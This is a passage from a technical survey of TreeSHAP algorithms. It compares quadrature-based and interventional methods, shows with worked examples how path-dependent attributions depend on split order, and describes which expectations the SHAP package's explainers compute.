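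*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the same integral but always evaluates the integrand at eight points. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features it is an approximation, but in the paper's tests the error was smaller than the rounding error of single-precision numbers, about 10⁻⁷. With a fixed number of points, the running time becomes O(TL), and a processor can evaluate several points at once.

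They measured the time to explain 1,000 predictions from each of twelve XGBoost models. On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as the original algorithm, with a median of 3.8. The smallest gain was for shallow trees with few features. For a model of 10,000 trees trained on images of clothing, the time fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. XGBoost has adopted the method, and the SHAP package uses XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

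The same tests included GPUTreeShap, which had earlier adapted the original algorithm to graphics processors. It assigns each root-to-leaf path to a group of threads, and packs short paths together so that few threads are idle. It still takes O(TLD²) operations, but performs many of them at once. For 1,000 trees on census data, GPUTreeShap took 1.6 seconds, compared with 7.8 seconds for the original algorithm on a CPU and 0.6 seconds for Quadrature-TreeSHAP on the same graphics processor. On the smallest census model, GPUTreeShap was slower than the CPU. It also could not run on trees deeper than 32.

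QuadraSHAP (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends quadrature to other models whose outputs are sums of products, such as some kernel methods and survival models. It can also calculate in advance how many quadrature points guarantee a chosen accuracy. For path-dependent values of trees, it evaluates the same polynomials as the other two quadrature methods.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared CPU times for random forests, in milliseconds per prediction. The last column gives the largest gap between the sum of the attributions and its correct value in forests of depth 100:

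| Algorithm | Synthetic data, 100,000 leaves | Film reviews, depth 20 | Emotions in text, depth 100 | Error in the sum, depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP | 254 | 27.4 | 341 | about 10^9 |
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | 130 | 18.4 | 326 | about 10^9 |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | 123 | timed out | 326 | about 10^9 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 66.5 | 6.8 | 43.2 | 10^186 to 10^271 |
| QuadraSHAP | 48.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | at most 10⁻¹³ |

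These forests predict probabilities, so an error of 10^9 makes the attributions useless. Depth 100 is unusual, though. Yang writes that most tree models in industry are no deeper than 16, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that the original algorithm became unstable only beyond depth 32. The risk is greatest for random forests whose trees have no tight depth limit. Linear TreeSHAP can fail much earlier. On synthetic data with ten features, its error in the sum was about 10 for a forest with 10,000 leaves.

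On a graphics processor, QuadraSHAP was faster than XGBoost's version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of 5.5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the software, since XGBoost prepares and transfers the trees again for every call, while QuadraSHAP keeps them in the processor's memory. Using eight points in QuadraSHAP, as XGBoost does, hardly changed the result. QuadraSHAP's eight-point attributions differed from the exact ones by at most 4·10⁻¹⁴ for these trees, which were at most 24 levels deep. XGBoost's differed by up to 2·10⁻⁶, which is consistent with its use of single-precision numbers.

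## What path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates

Lundberg and colleagues intended Algorithm 1, the slow recursion, to estimate the conditional expectation, but in the worked example it gave neither the conditional nor the marginal Shapley values. The fast algorithms produce the same results as the recursion, so they have the same problem. The attributions also depend on the order in which the tree splits on the features, even when that order doesn't change any prediction.

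### Two trees for one function

The tree in the worked example splits on feature 1 first. A tree that splits on feature 2 first can compute the same function, x1(1 + x2). Trained on the same ten rows, it has these covers:

| Node | Cover | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 10 | split on feature 2 |
| x2 = 0 | 5 | split on feature 1 |
| x2 = 0, x1 = 0 | 4 | leaf with value 0 |
| x2 = 0, x1 = 1 | 1 | leaf with value 1 |
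| x2 = 1 | 5 | split on feature 1 |
| x2 = 1, x1 = 0 | 1 | leaf with value 0 |
| x2 = 1, x1 = 1 | 4 | leaf with value 2 |

The explained input is still (1,1). If only feature 1 is known, the weight divides equally at the root and then follows the explained input to the leaves with values 1 and 2, so v({1}) = 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5. If only feature 2 is known, the whole weight goes to the branch with x2 = 1 and divides there, so v({2}) = 0.2·0 + 0.8·2 = 1.6. As before, v(∅) = 0.9 and v({1,2}) = 2. Therefore

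φ_1 = ½(1.5 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 0.5

φ_2 = ½(1.6 − 0.9) + ½(2 − 1.5) = 0.6

| Version | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 at the root | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 at the root | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The two trees make the same prediction for every input, but feature 1 gets more than six times as much credit as feature 2 in the first tree and less credit than feature 2 in the second.

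In both trees, the recursion gives the conditional value when only the root's feature is known, and the marginal value when only the other feature is known. A forest that averages the two trees would get attributions of 0.725 and 0.375, halfway between the marginal and conditional answers, and other mixtures of trees would give other blends.

### Why the branch shares are wrong

When a node splits on a missing feature, the recursion divides the weight between the two branches in proportion to the number of the node's training samples that go down each. Only samples that satisfy the conditions at every split above the node reach it, so the proportions depend on all of those splits, whether or not their features are known, but not on any splits below.

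Consider a leaf at the end of a path with d splits, and let C_k mean that a training sample takes the path's branch at split k. If the explained input passes all the tests on known features, the recursion gives the leaf the weight

Π_k P(C_k | C_1, …, C_(k−1))

where the product runs over the splits on missing features. For the marginal expectation, each factor should depend only on the earlier tests of missing features. For the conditional expectation, it should also depend on the values of all the known features, wherever the tree tests them.

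In the tree with feature 1 at the root, if only x2 = 1 is known, the recursion sends half the weight right at the first split because half the samples go that way. But four of the five rows with x2 = 1 also have x1 = 1, so computing the conditional expectation requires sending 0.8 of the weight right. The recursion doesn't use feature 2 until the lower split, and it never corrects the weights it assigned at the root.

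If only feature 1 is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses a share of 4/5 at the lower split, because only rows with x1 = 1 reach that node. This share is correct for the conditional expectation, but for the marginal expectation it should be 5/10.

For features with many values, the recursion may not match the conditional expectation even when all the known features come first. If a tree splits on age at 50, the shares used for a 67-year-old below that split are computed from everyone over 50, while the conditional expectation would use only people aged 67.

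These errors disappear when the features are independent. Each share depends only on earlier tests of the same feature, and the shares for one feature multiply to the probability that it falls in the leaf's range. Multiplying these probabilities across the missing features gives their joint probability. The recursion therefore gives the marginal expectation, which equals the conditional one. In the independent version of the worked example, both trees give 0.875 and 0.375.

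This equality holds exactly for the population. In a finite sample, even independent features have small chance correlations, so some difference usually remains.

### Counterexamples with two features

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, give a similar counterexample. Their dataset has six rows: two each of (0,0) and (1,1), and one each of (0,1) and (1,0). The tree splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. If we know only that x2 = 0, three rows match, and two of them have x1 = 0. The conditional expectation is therefore

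(2/3)·f(0,0) + (1/3)·f(1,0)

Algorithm 1 gives both terms a weight of 1/2. Van den Broeck and colleagues explain that it does not normalise by the probability of the known values.

Algorithm 1's weights of 1/2 are correct for the marginal expectation here, but its weights are not marginal in every case. If we know only that x1 = 0, it gives f(0,0) and f(0,1) weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the same tree. These are the conditional weights, and the marginal ones would again be 1/2 each.

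Users had already noticed the problem. In a 2019 GitHub discussion titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*, one user described a test of a single-tree XGBoost model with two features. Exchanging the features changed neither the data distribution nor the predictions, so they should have had equal importance, but TreeSHAP gave them different values.

The same effect occurs with the model x1·x2 on the data from the worked example. For the input (1,1), the marginal and conditional versions both give each feature 0.3. If the tree splits on feature 1 first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 0.45 and 0.15. This does not violate the symmetry axiom, because the recursion assigns the features different values, v({1}) = 0.8 and v({2}) = 0.5. That difference comes only from the order of the splits.

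One reply in the discussion pointed out that Algorithm 1 is the same as Jerome Friedman's 2001 method for computing partial dependence, which is another name for the marginal expectation with some features fixed. Friedman's method for trees is only an approximation, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) shows that it has the same error as path-dependent TreeSHAP. The reply concluded that TreeSHAP uses marginal expectations, but both methods only approximate them.

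### Dependence on the tree's structure

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions to any two models that always make the same predictions. Marginal and conditional Shapley values have this property because they depend only on the function f and the data distribution. The two trees in the worked example show that path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks it.

This weakens an argument for TreeSHAP over the Saabas method, which can give a feature a smaller attribution when the feature becomes more important to the model. The two symptoms in Lundberg and colleagues' example were independent, so TreeSHAP could not have the same problem there.

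When features are correlated, a feature's path-dependent attribution can fall even though the model has changed to depend on it more. Suppose a tree computes x1(1 + x2) with feature 2 at the root, and we replace it with a tree that computes x1(1 + 2x2) with feature 1 at the root. Feature 2's Shapley value rises from 0.3 to 0.6 with marginal expectations and from 0.45 to 0.75 with conditional expectations, but its path-dependent attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The consistency axiom still holds for the value function v that the recursion computes, because feature 2's contributions to that v also fall.

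Random forests can produce either of the two equivalent trees, because they often consider only some of the features at each split. A standard algorithm that considers every feature would never produce the second tree. In the worked example, it would split on feature 1 first, because that reduces the mean squared error by 0.81, compared with 0.49 for feature 2.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, answer this objection with an example in which the first split is almost a tie. It has two features between −1 and 1, and the model's output depends only on their signs:

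| x1 | x2 | Share of data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| positive | negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| negative | positive | 27% | 1 |
| positive | positive | 39% | 2 |

After the first split, the remaining mean squared error is about 0.158 if the tree splits on feature 1 and 0.160 if it splits on feature 2. A slightly different training sample could therefore change the choice. For inputs with a negative x1 and a positive x2, the attributions are:

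| Version | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

So for at least 27% of the data, the order of the features depends on which of two nearly equal splits the algorithm chose. Filom and colleagues, who work at a financial services company, note that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A reversal like this could change the reasons an applicant receives.

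They also prove that marginal and path-dependent attributions are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending all of a tree's split thresholds across the input space. Conditional attributions can vary within a cell because they depend on the exact feature values.

Marginal attributions are sums of leaf values multiplied by the probabilities of grid cells, and the tree does not generally store these probabilities. Path-dependent attributions use only the shares of data in the tree's leaves, and can contain ratios of these shares. More training data makes the shares more accurate, but the two formulas remain different, so path-dependent values need not converge to the marginal ones.

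Filom and colleagues also trained models on four public datasets with CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, three libraries for boosted trees. On the superconductor dataset, any two models made nearly the same predictions, with R² between 0.978 and 0.991. But the average tree had 256 leaves in CatBoost, 31 in LightGBM and 42 in XGBoost, and used about 7, 23 and 25 different features, respectively. Models with similar predictions can therefore differ greatly in the structure that path-dependent TreeSHAP relies on. Filom and colleagues did not measure how much the attributions differed as a result.

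### The size of the error

Liu and colleagues also prove that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees and need not converge to the marginal Shapley values. In simulations, they trained XGBoost models on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.3 and compared the attributions with the exact marginal Shapley values. With more data, the error shrank for a correct marginal estimator but not for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

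The marginal estimator was more accurate even when the features were uncorrelated. It uses every background row to estimate each probability, whereas a branch share uses only the rows that reached the node.

On real data, they split the predictions of XGBoost models for 96 datasets into main effects and interactions, which also make up Shapley values. They then compared the average size of the most important parts under different methods. In 33 datasets, Friedman's path-dependent method differed by more than 30% from a marginal calculation that used all the background data. A marginal calculation with only 50 background rows differed that much in 18 datasets, and one with 100 rows in 9. On this measure, a small background sample was usually better than the shares stored in the tree.

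The two methods also differed on census income data. In the marginal calculation, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the predicted income of husbands of prime working age, but not of wives. The path-dependent method showed no such effect for either group.

### Corrected conditional estimators

These errors measure the distance from the marginal Shapley values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) instead treats path-dependent TreeSHAP as an estimator of the conditional Shapley values, and proposes two estimators to replace it.

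Their Discrete estimator selects the training rows that match the known values and finds the fraction that ends in each leaf. In the worked example, five rows have x2 = 1, and four of them end in the leaf with value 2, so v({2}) = 1.6 in either tree, which is the correct conditional value. The method first divides each continuous feature into ten ranges with equal numbers of rows. When many features are known, few rows match, and the estimates become noisy.

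The Leaf estimator matches rows less strictly. For each leaf that the known values allow, it takes the rows that pass the leaf's tests on the known features and computes the fraction that end in that leaf. Because these fractions may not add up to 1, it rescales them so that they do.

The Leaf estimator reduces the error but does not always remove it. Suppose feature 1 is at the root and only feature 2 is known. The leaf with value 0 has no test on feature 2, so all ten rows count, and five of them end there, a fraction of 0.5. For the leaf with value 2, the fraction is 0.8. After rescaling, the estimate is 2·0.8/1.3, or about 1.23, compared with 1.0 from the recursion and the correct value of 1.6. The resulting attributions are about 0.83 and 0.27. With feature 2 at the root, the estimator gives the correct attributions, 0.65 and 0.45, so it too depends on the tree's structure. Amoukou and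 colleagues argue that it becomes accurate as the leaves get smaller.

They tested it on a random forest trained on 10,000 samples with five normally distributed features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7. Because they knew the distribution, they could estimate the true conditional Shapley values by simulation. For each of 1,000 new inputs, they added up the relative errors of the five attributions. The average total was 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, which is an average error of about 66% and 18% per feature. When they varied the correlation, TreeSHAP did well for independent features but became less accurate than the Leaf estimator as the correlation increased.

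*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) compared the value functions directly. For a decision tree with three normally distributed features, the recursion's estimates of the expected output given one feature were far from the true values, while the Leaf estimator's were close.

The Leaf estimator is much slower than TreeSHAP. It took 64 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions on census data, while TreeSHAP took 3.3. For a model with 500 features, it took 65 seconds and TreeSHAP took 0.1. A fast and exact correction for every tree is unlikely to exist, because Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the conditional calculation on a dataset is #P-hard.

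### Can the tree define its own distribution?

One defence of path-dependent TreeSHAP is that it gives exact conditional values for a distribution defined by the tree rather than by the data. According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, the 2018 paper claimed the values are exact when a tree defines both the model and the distribution.

This works for the first tree in the worked example. The tree does not test feature 2 when x1 = 0, so its covers don't show how feature 2 is distributed in that case. If we assume that feature 2 equals 1 in 80% of those cases, as it does when x1 = 1, the conditional values are exactly 1.8 and 1.0.

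It fails for the second tree, which has a separate leaf for each of the four combinations, so its covers determine the whole distribution. This is the original distribution, under which the conditional v({1}) is 1.8, but the recursion gives 1.5.

A weaker interpretation holds for every tree. The recursion's v(S) is exactly the expected output of a random walk from the root that follows the explained input at splits on known features and, at splits on missing ones, chooses each branch with probability proportional to its cover. This definition is coherent, but it depends on the order of splits, which the training algorithm chose to improve predictions rather than to describe how the features are related.

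The method still has practical advantages. It needs no background data, so users can explain a saved model without access to the training set. The covers usually summarise all the training data, and the method avoids the sampling noise that comes from choosing background rows. If every tree uses only one feature, as in a boosted model of single-split trees, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives exactly the marginal Shapley values for the training data, however correlated the features are. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the problem when they write that path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP differ "whenever features are correlated".

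Researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Sarpong and Commey list it as an empirical conditional expectation, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes Algorithm 1 as computing conditional expectations. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls it an approximation of conditional expectations that implicitly assumes independence. That assumption explains v({2}) = 1.0 in the first tree but not v({1}) = 1.8, which uses the correlation. Liu and colleagues evaluate it as an estimator of marginal expectations. Filom and colleagues define it as a separate value function that takes the tree itself as an input. Only this last description fits both trees in the worked example.

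## How interventional TreeSHAP works

Interventional TreeSHAP runs background data through the tree and computes the Shapley values of the marginal expectation over those rows. It doesn't use the covers stored in the tree, so it gives the same attributions for any two trees that compute the same function. *Explainable AI for Trees* introduced the algorithm as Independent Tree SHAP but didn't include a proof, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022) supplied in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

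### One game for each background row

Because the Shapley formula is linear in v, the marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over all background rows. With B rows,

φ_i(v) = (1/B) Σ_k φ_i(v_k)

Here v_k is the baseline game for row k, in which every missing feature takes its value from that row. For each coalition, the input therefore reaches a single leaf, so the algorithm never splits weight between branches.

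In the worked example, the attributions for the four baselines average to (0.8, 0.3). Neither these attributions nor their weights depend on which feature is at the root, so both trees give the same result.

### One tree and one baseline

For a single tree and a single baseline, the algorithm starts at the root and keeps two lists. The known list holds features that must come from the explained input to reach the current node, and the missing list holds features that must come from the baseline. At each split, there are three possibilities:

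- The explained input and the baseline take the same branch. The algorithm follows it and leaves the lists unchanged.
- They take different branches, and the feature is on neither list. The algorithm visits both branches. It adds the feature to the known list on the explained input's branch and to the missing list on the baseline's branch.
- They take different branches, and the feature is already on a list. The algorithm follows the explained input if the feature is on the known list, and the baseline if it is on the missing list. A feature cannot be known at one split and missing at another.

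Suppose the algorithm reaches a leaf with p features on the known list and q on the missing list. A coalition leads to this leaf only if it contains all p features and none of the q. The leaf therefore adds the following amounts to the attributions:

- for each feature on the known list: (leaf value) · (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!
- for each feature on the missing list: −(leaf value) · p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

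Each fraction is the probability that, when features are added in a random order, a given feature changes whether the input reaches the leaf. A feature on the known list brings the input to the leaf if it is added after the other p − 1 features on that list and before all q features on the missing list. A feature on the missing list takes the input away from the leaf if it is added after all p features on the known list and before the other q − 1 on its own list. Features on neither list get no credit from this leaf.

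For the explained input (1,1), the baseline (0,0) and the tree with feature 1 at the root, the leaves contribute:

| Leaf value | Known list | Missing list | Added to φ_1 | Added to φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | – | 1 | 1 |

The totals are 1.5 and 0.5. They stay the same if feature 2 is at the root instead, because the leaves with values 1 and 2 have the same lists as before and the other two leaves have value 0.

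As printed, the pseudocode in *Explainable AI for Trees* returns zero at any leaf with an empty known list, which looks like a misprint. For the baseline (1,0), this would omit a contribution of −1 and give feature 2 an attribution of 2 instead of 1.

### The cost

The algorithm often visits only a small part of the tree. If the explained input and the baseline fall on different sides of the tree's thresholds for only three features, combinations of their feature values can reach at most 2³ = 8 leaves, however large the tree is.

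In the worst case, the algorithm visits every node. The published algorithm avoids looping over both lists at each leaf, which would add a factor for the number of features to the running time. The features on a leaf's known list all receive the same amount, as do those on its missing list, so each leaf passes only two numbers up the tree. At a split where the algorithm visited both branches, the feature receives the positive total from the explained input's branch and the negative total from the baseline's branch. The algorithm then adds the two branches' positive totals together, does the same for their negative totals, and passes both sums up the tree.

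This takes constant time per node. For T trees with L leaves each and B background rows, explaining one prediction takes O(TBL) time. *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200 background rows. For 1,000 full trees of depth D = 10, T·B·L is then about 2·10^8, compared with 10^8 for T·L·D² in the original path-dependent algorithm. But the interventional algorithm's running time grows with every added background row, and explaining n predictions takes O(nTBL) time. With a million predictions and a million background rows, it must process a trillion pairs of predictions and background rows for each tree.

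### Linear functions in the leaves

Some tree models store a linear function in each leaf instead of a constant. *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) extends the algorithm to these models. In such trees, a feature can receive credit even if no split on the path tests it, because it may appear in the leaf's function.

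The model x1(1 + x2) needs only one split in this form. The leaf for x1 = 0 returns 0, and the leaf for x1 = 1 returns 1 + x2. With the baseline (0,0), feature 2 adds 1 if it joins after feature 1 and nothing if it joins before, so its attribution is 0.5. Feature 1 adds 1 when it joins first and 2 when it joins second, which gives 1.5. In general, a feature that is on neither list and has coefficient w in the leaf's function receives

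w · (x_j − b_j) · p! q! / (p + q + 1)!

where x_j and b_j are its values in the explained input and the baseline. The fraction is the probability that the feature joins after all p features on the known list and before all q on the missing list.

### Counting rows instead of repeating them

Many background rows pass and fail the same tests on the path to a given leaf, and those rows are interchangeable at that leaf. The algorithm can therefore count once how many rows have each pattern of passes and fails, and reuse the counts for every prediction.

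The leaf with value 2 in the first tree of the worked example has two tests, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The explained input passes both. The table shows what each background row would contribute through this leaf, along with the row's true share of the data and the share that path-dependent TreeSHAP infers from the covers:

| Background row | Tests passed | True share | Share from covers | Added to φ_1 | Added to φ_2 |
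|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,1) | second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,0) | neither | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With the true shares, the leaf adds 0.6 to each attribution. The leaf with value 1 adds 0.2 to the first and subtracts 0.3 from the second, for totals of 0.8 and 0.3. With the shares from the covers, the same calculation gives the path-dependent values, 0.95 and 0.15. The two sets of shares differ only for the rows with x1 = 0, where the tree never tests feature 2.

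Zern and colleagues introduced this kind of counting. It reduces the running time from O(nTBL) to O(BTL + nT·3^D·D), where D is the depth of the trees, so the number of predictions no longer multiplies the number of background rows. The factor 3^D comes from the three outcomes that matter for each test on a path: both the explained input and the row pass, only the input passes, or only the row passes. If both fail, no coalition reaches the leaf.

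They explained 100 predictions from a model of 1,000 trees trained on a dataset of songs and their release years. The original interventional algorithm took 20 seconds with 1,000 background rows, so it would have taken about two hours with all 387,000 available rows. Counting all the rows took 207 seconds, and the explanations then took 8 seconds. Preparation is slower for linear leaves because it also requires the average feature values of each group of rows. It took about 100 minutes on the same dataset.

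### Woodelf

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) went further in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. Their algorithm, Woodelf, writes the condition for reaching a leaf as a logical formula, such as "feature 1 is known and feature 2 is missing". For each leaf it works in four steps:

1. Count the background rows with each pattern of passed tests.
2. Calculate the Shapley values for every possible pair of patterns, one for an explained input and one for a background row.
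3. Average these values over the background patterns, weighted by their counts. This gives a table with one entry for each pattern the explained input could have.
4. Find the pattern of each explained input and look up its entry.

The part of the computation that grows as 3^D no longer depends on the number of predictions. To compute path-dependent values, Woodelf changes only step 1, replacing the counts with products of cover ratios, as in the table above.

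Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on a dataset of network connections, using 100 trees of depth 6. They explained 3 million predictions with 4.9 million background rows. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, while Zern and colleagues' method took 44 minutes. Nadel and Wettenstein estimated that the SHAP package's algorithm would have taken eight years.

Deep trees remained a problem, since the factor 3^D is already about 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced this factor to 2^D·D. If both the explained input and the background row pass a feature's tests, the leaf puts no condition on that feature. Every coalition either contains the feature or does not, so the algorithm can calculate the "known" and "missing" cases and add them to get the "no condition" case.

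They compared the methods on a fraud-detection dataset with 118,108 predictions, 472,432 background rows and 100 trees. Asterisks mark times that they extrapolated from smaller runs:

| Algorithm | Depth 6 | Depth 12 | Depth 15 | Depth 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | 33 days* | 97 days* | 134 days* | 209 days* |
| Zern and colleagues | 186 s | 3.8 hours | 12.8 hours* | out of memory |
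| Woodelf | 12 s | 58 min | 36 hours* | out of memory |
| Woodelf-HD | 14 s | 104 s | 285 s | 3 hours |
| Woodelf-HD, graphics processor | 18 s | 99 s | 171 s | 12 min |

The amount of computation still grows exponentially with tree depth. Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both this growth and computation that scales with the number of predictions times the number of background rows. For very deep trees with a small background sample, the original algorithm may still be better. *Woodelf++* (2026) applies the same approach to partial dependence plots.

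### Interactions

Averaging over baselines also works for interactions. For two features, the interaction is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). In the worked example, this equals 1 for the baseline (0,0) and 0 for the other three, so the marginal interaction is 0.4.

Laberge and Pequignot adapted their proof to the Shapley–Taylor index, which reports interactions separately from each feature's individual effect. In the example, the index gives individual effects of 0.6 and 0.1 and an interaction of 0.4, which again add up to 1.1. The shortcut of passing two numbers up the tree does not work for this index, so the algorithm has to go through the pairs of features at each leaf. They also extended the method to treat the several 0/1 columns that encode a categorical feature as one feature.

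Thies and colleagues extended the leaf formula to interactions among any number of features and to other indices, including Banzhaf interactions. Each interaction takes one pass through the tree, while an earlier approach based on Fourier coefficients could take time exponential in the tree's depth. Thies and colleagues needed this to extract interactions from surrogate trees. Witter and colleagues' regression-adjusted estimator similarly needs the surrogate's exact Shapley values. The number of interactions can still be large, but features that never appear on the same path don't interact. The shapiq package computes these interactions for scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM models, using a background dataset that the user supplies.

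### Exact for the supplied rows

Interventional TreeSHAP is exact for the supplied background rows. Apart from rounding, it gives the same attributions as evaluating the marginal v(S) on those rows for all 2^M coalitions. If the rows are a sample from a larger population, the attributions still contain sampling error.

Suppose the proportions in the worked example describe a large population, and we draw background rows from it at random. The attribution of feature 1 then has a standard deviation of about 0.08 around its true value of 0.8 with 100 rows, and about 0.026 with 1,000 rows. Neither repeating the calculation with the same rows nor checking the sum of the attributions will reveal this sampling error.

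Zern and colleagues measured this error for boosted models with linear leaves. They compared attributions from random subsamples with those from the full background data and averaged the R² over the features:

| Dataset | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Computer activity | 0.79 | 0.983 |
| House prices | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| Sulfur recovery | 0.98 | 0.998 |

In the worst of ten subsamples of 100 rows, the R² for computer activity was only 0.69. This matters because, as Nadel and Wettenstein note, the SHAP package used at most 100 background rows.

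The result is also exact only for the trees' own output. *Explainable AI for Trees* developed the algorithm partly to explain transformed outputs, such as the model's loss on each prediction. For these, the algorithm approximates the Shapley values by scaling each row's attributions so that they add up to the change in the transformed output. In the worked example with the baseline (0,0), the square of the output rises from 0 to 4, so scaling the attributions of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 3 and 1. The exact Shapley values of the squared output are 2.5 and 1.5.

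## Which expectation the SHAP package computes

In most cases, the SHAP package computes marginal expectations by default. The main exception is TreeExplainer, which returns path-dependent values if the user supplies no background data.

An explainer is a class in the package that runs one of its algorithms. Some explainers also accept a masker, an object that fills in the missing features. The table shows the current behaviour of four explainers:

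| Explainer | Value function | What the user supplies | Is this the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelExplainer | marginal | model function and background data | yes |
| PermutationExplainer | marginal | model function and background data | yes, unless the user chooses another masker |
| LinearExplainer | marginal | linear model, and background data or its mean and covariance | yes |
| LinearExplainer, correlation option | conditional, assuming normally distributed features | the same, with the Impute masker | no |
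| TreeExplainer with background data | marginal | tree model and background data | yes, if the user supplies data |
| TreeExplainer without background data | path-dependent | tree model | yes, if the user supplies no data |

### KernelExplainer and PermutationExplainer

KernelExplainer replaces missing features with their values in the background data, according to SHAP's documentation. This computes the marginal expectation in equation 11 of the 2017 paper. If the background is a single mean input, the calculation reduces to equation 12.

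The default settings can prevent KernelExplainer from reaching the exact Shapley values. Since version 0.47, its lasso has kept only ten features by default. With eleven equally important features, one therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though the default number of evaluations covers every coalition. The previous default applied no penalty if the sample covered at least 20% of the coalitions, so all eleven would have received equal attributions. Upgrading can therefore change the attributions for the same model and data. Raising the limit to the model's number of features avoids the problem.

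PermutationExplainer has no such limit. It adds the features in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages each feature's two contributions. According to SHAP's documentation, one such cycle gives exact Shapley values for any model without interactions among three or more features.

By default, PermutationExplainer runs ten cycles. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that takes up to 62,000 model calls per prediction, compared with 210,800 with KernelExplainer's default settings.

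### LinearExplainer

By default, LinearExplainer uses the Linear SHAP formula, which gives a linear model's exact marginal Shapley values.

LinearExplainer's correlation option is the only setting in the table designed to compute the conditional expectation from the 2017 definition. It uses a method from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Users previously selected it with `feature_perturbation="correlation_dependent"`, but the recommended way is now the Impute masker, which predicts missing values from the known ones. Computing the result for every coalition would take too long with many features, so LinearExplainer estimates a transformation from 1,000 samples and reuses it for every prediction.

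According to SHAP's documentation, this option assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The average of a missing feature is then a linear function of the known values. For a linear model, the option works whenever these averages are linear, even if the features are not normal. With the model f = x1 and the data of the worked example, the option's target for (1,1) is the correct conditional answer, 0.35 and 0.15.

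If the averages are not linear, the result can be wrong. Suppose again that X1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X2 = X1², and the model returns x2. For the input (0,0), the correct conditional attribution is −1/3 for each feature. The two features have zero correlation, which implies independence under the normal assumption, so the computed attributions are 0 for X1 and −2/3 for X2.

### TreeExplainer

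Adding a single argument can change what TreeExplainer computes. TreeExplainer(model) gives path-dependent values, while TreeExplainer(model, data) gives marginal ones. The worked example had two equivalent trees, and for the input (1,1) their attributions are:

| Tree | Without background data | With all ten rows as background |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at the root | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
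| Feature 2 at the root | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.3 |

For the second tree, adding the data changes which feature is more important. TreeExplainer can check that the attributions sum to the right total, but every pair in the table passes that check.

With the same background data, TreeExplainer's interventional setting computes the Shapley values that KernelExplainer estimates. In Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, KernelSHAP's values for an XGBoost model of census income converge to the interventional TreeSHAP values as the number of evaluations grows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP generally computes different values, so comparing them with KernelSHAP's doesn't show whether either implementation is correct.

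SHAP's documentation introduces the choice between TreeExplainer's two settings by stating that "SHAP values rely on conditional expectations". This is true of the 2017 definition, but it doesn't match either setting. The interventional setting computes marginal expectations, which the documentation justifies by citing a causal argument from Dominik Janzing and colleagues. The path-dependent setting generally computes neither marginal nor conditional expectations.

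### What the general Explainer selects

Many users call the general class, Explainer, which chooses an algorithm based on the model and the masker. In an earlier version of the source code, SHAP's *_explainer.py*, it first looks for a method designed for the model, trying LinearExplainer, then TreeExplainer, then an explainer for additive models. If none applies and the user has supplied a table of background data, Explainer evaluates every coalition when there are ten features or fewer and uses PermutationExplainer when there are more.

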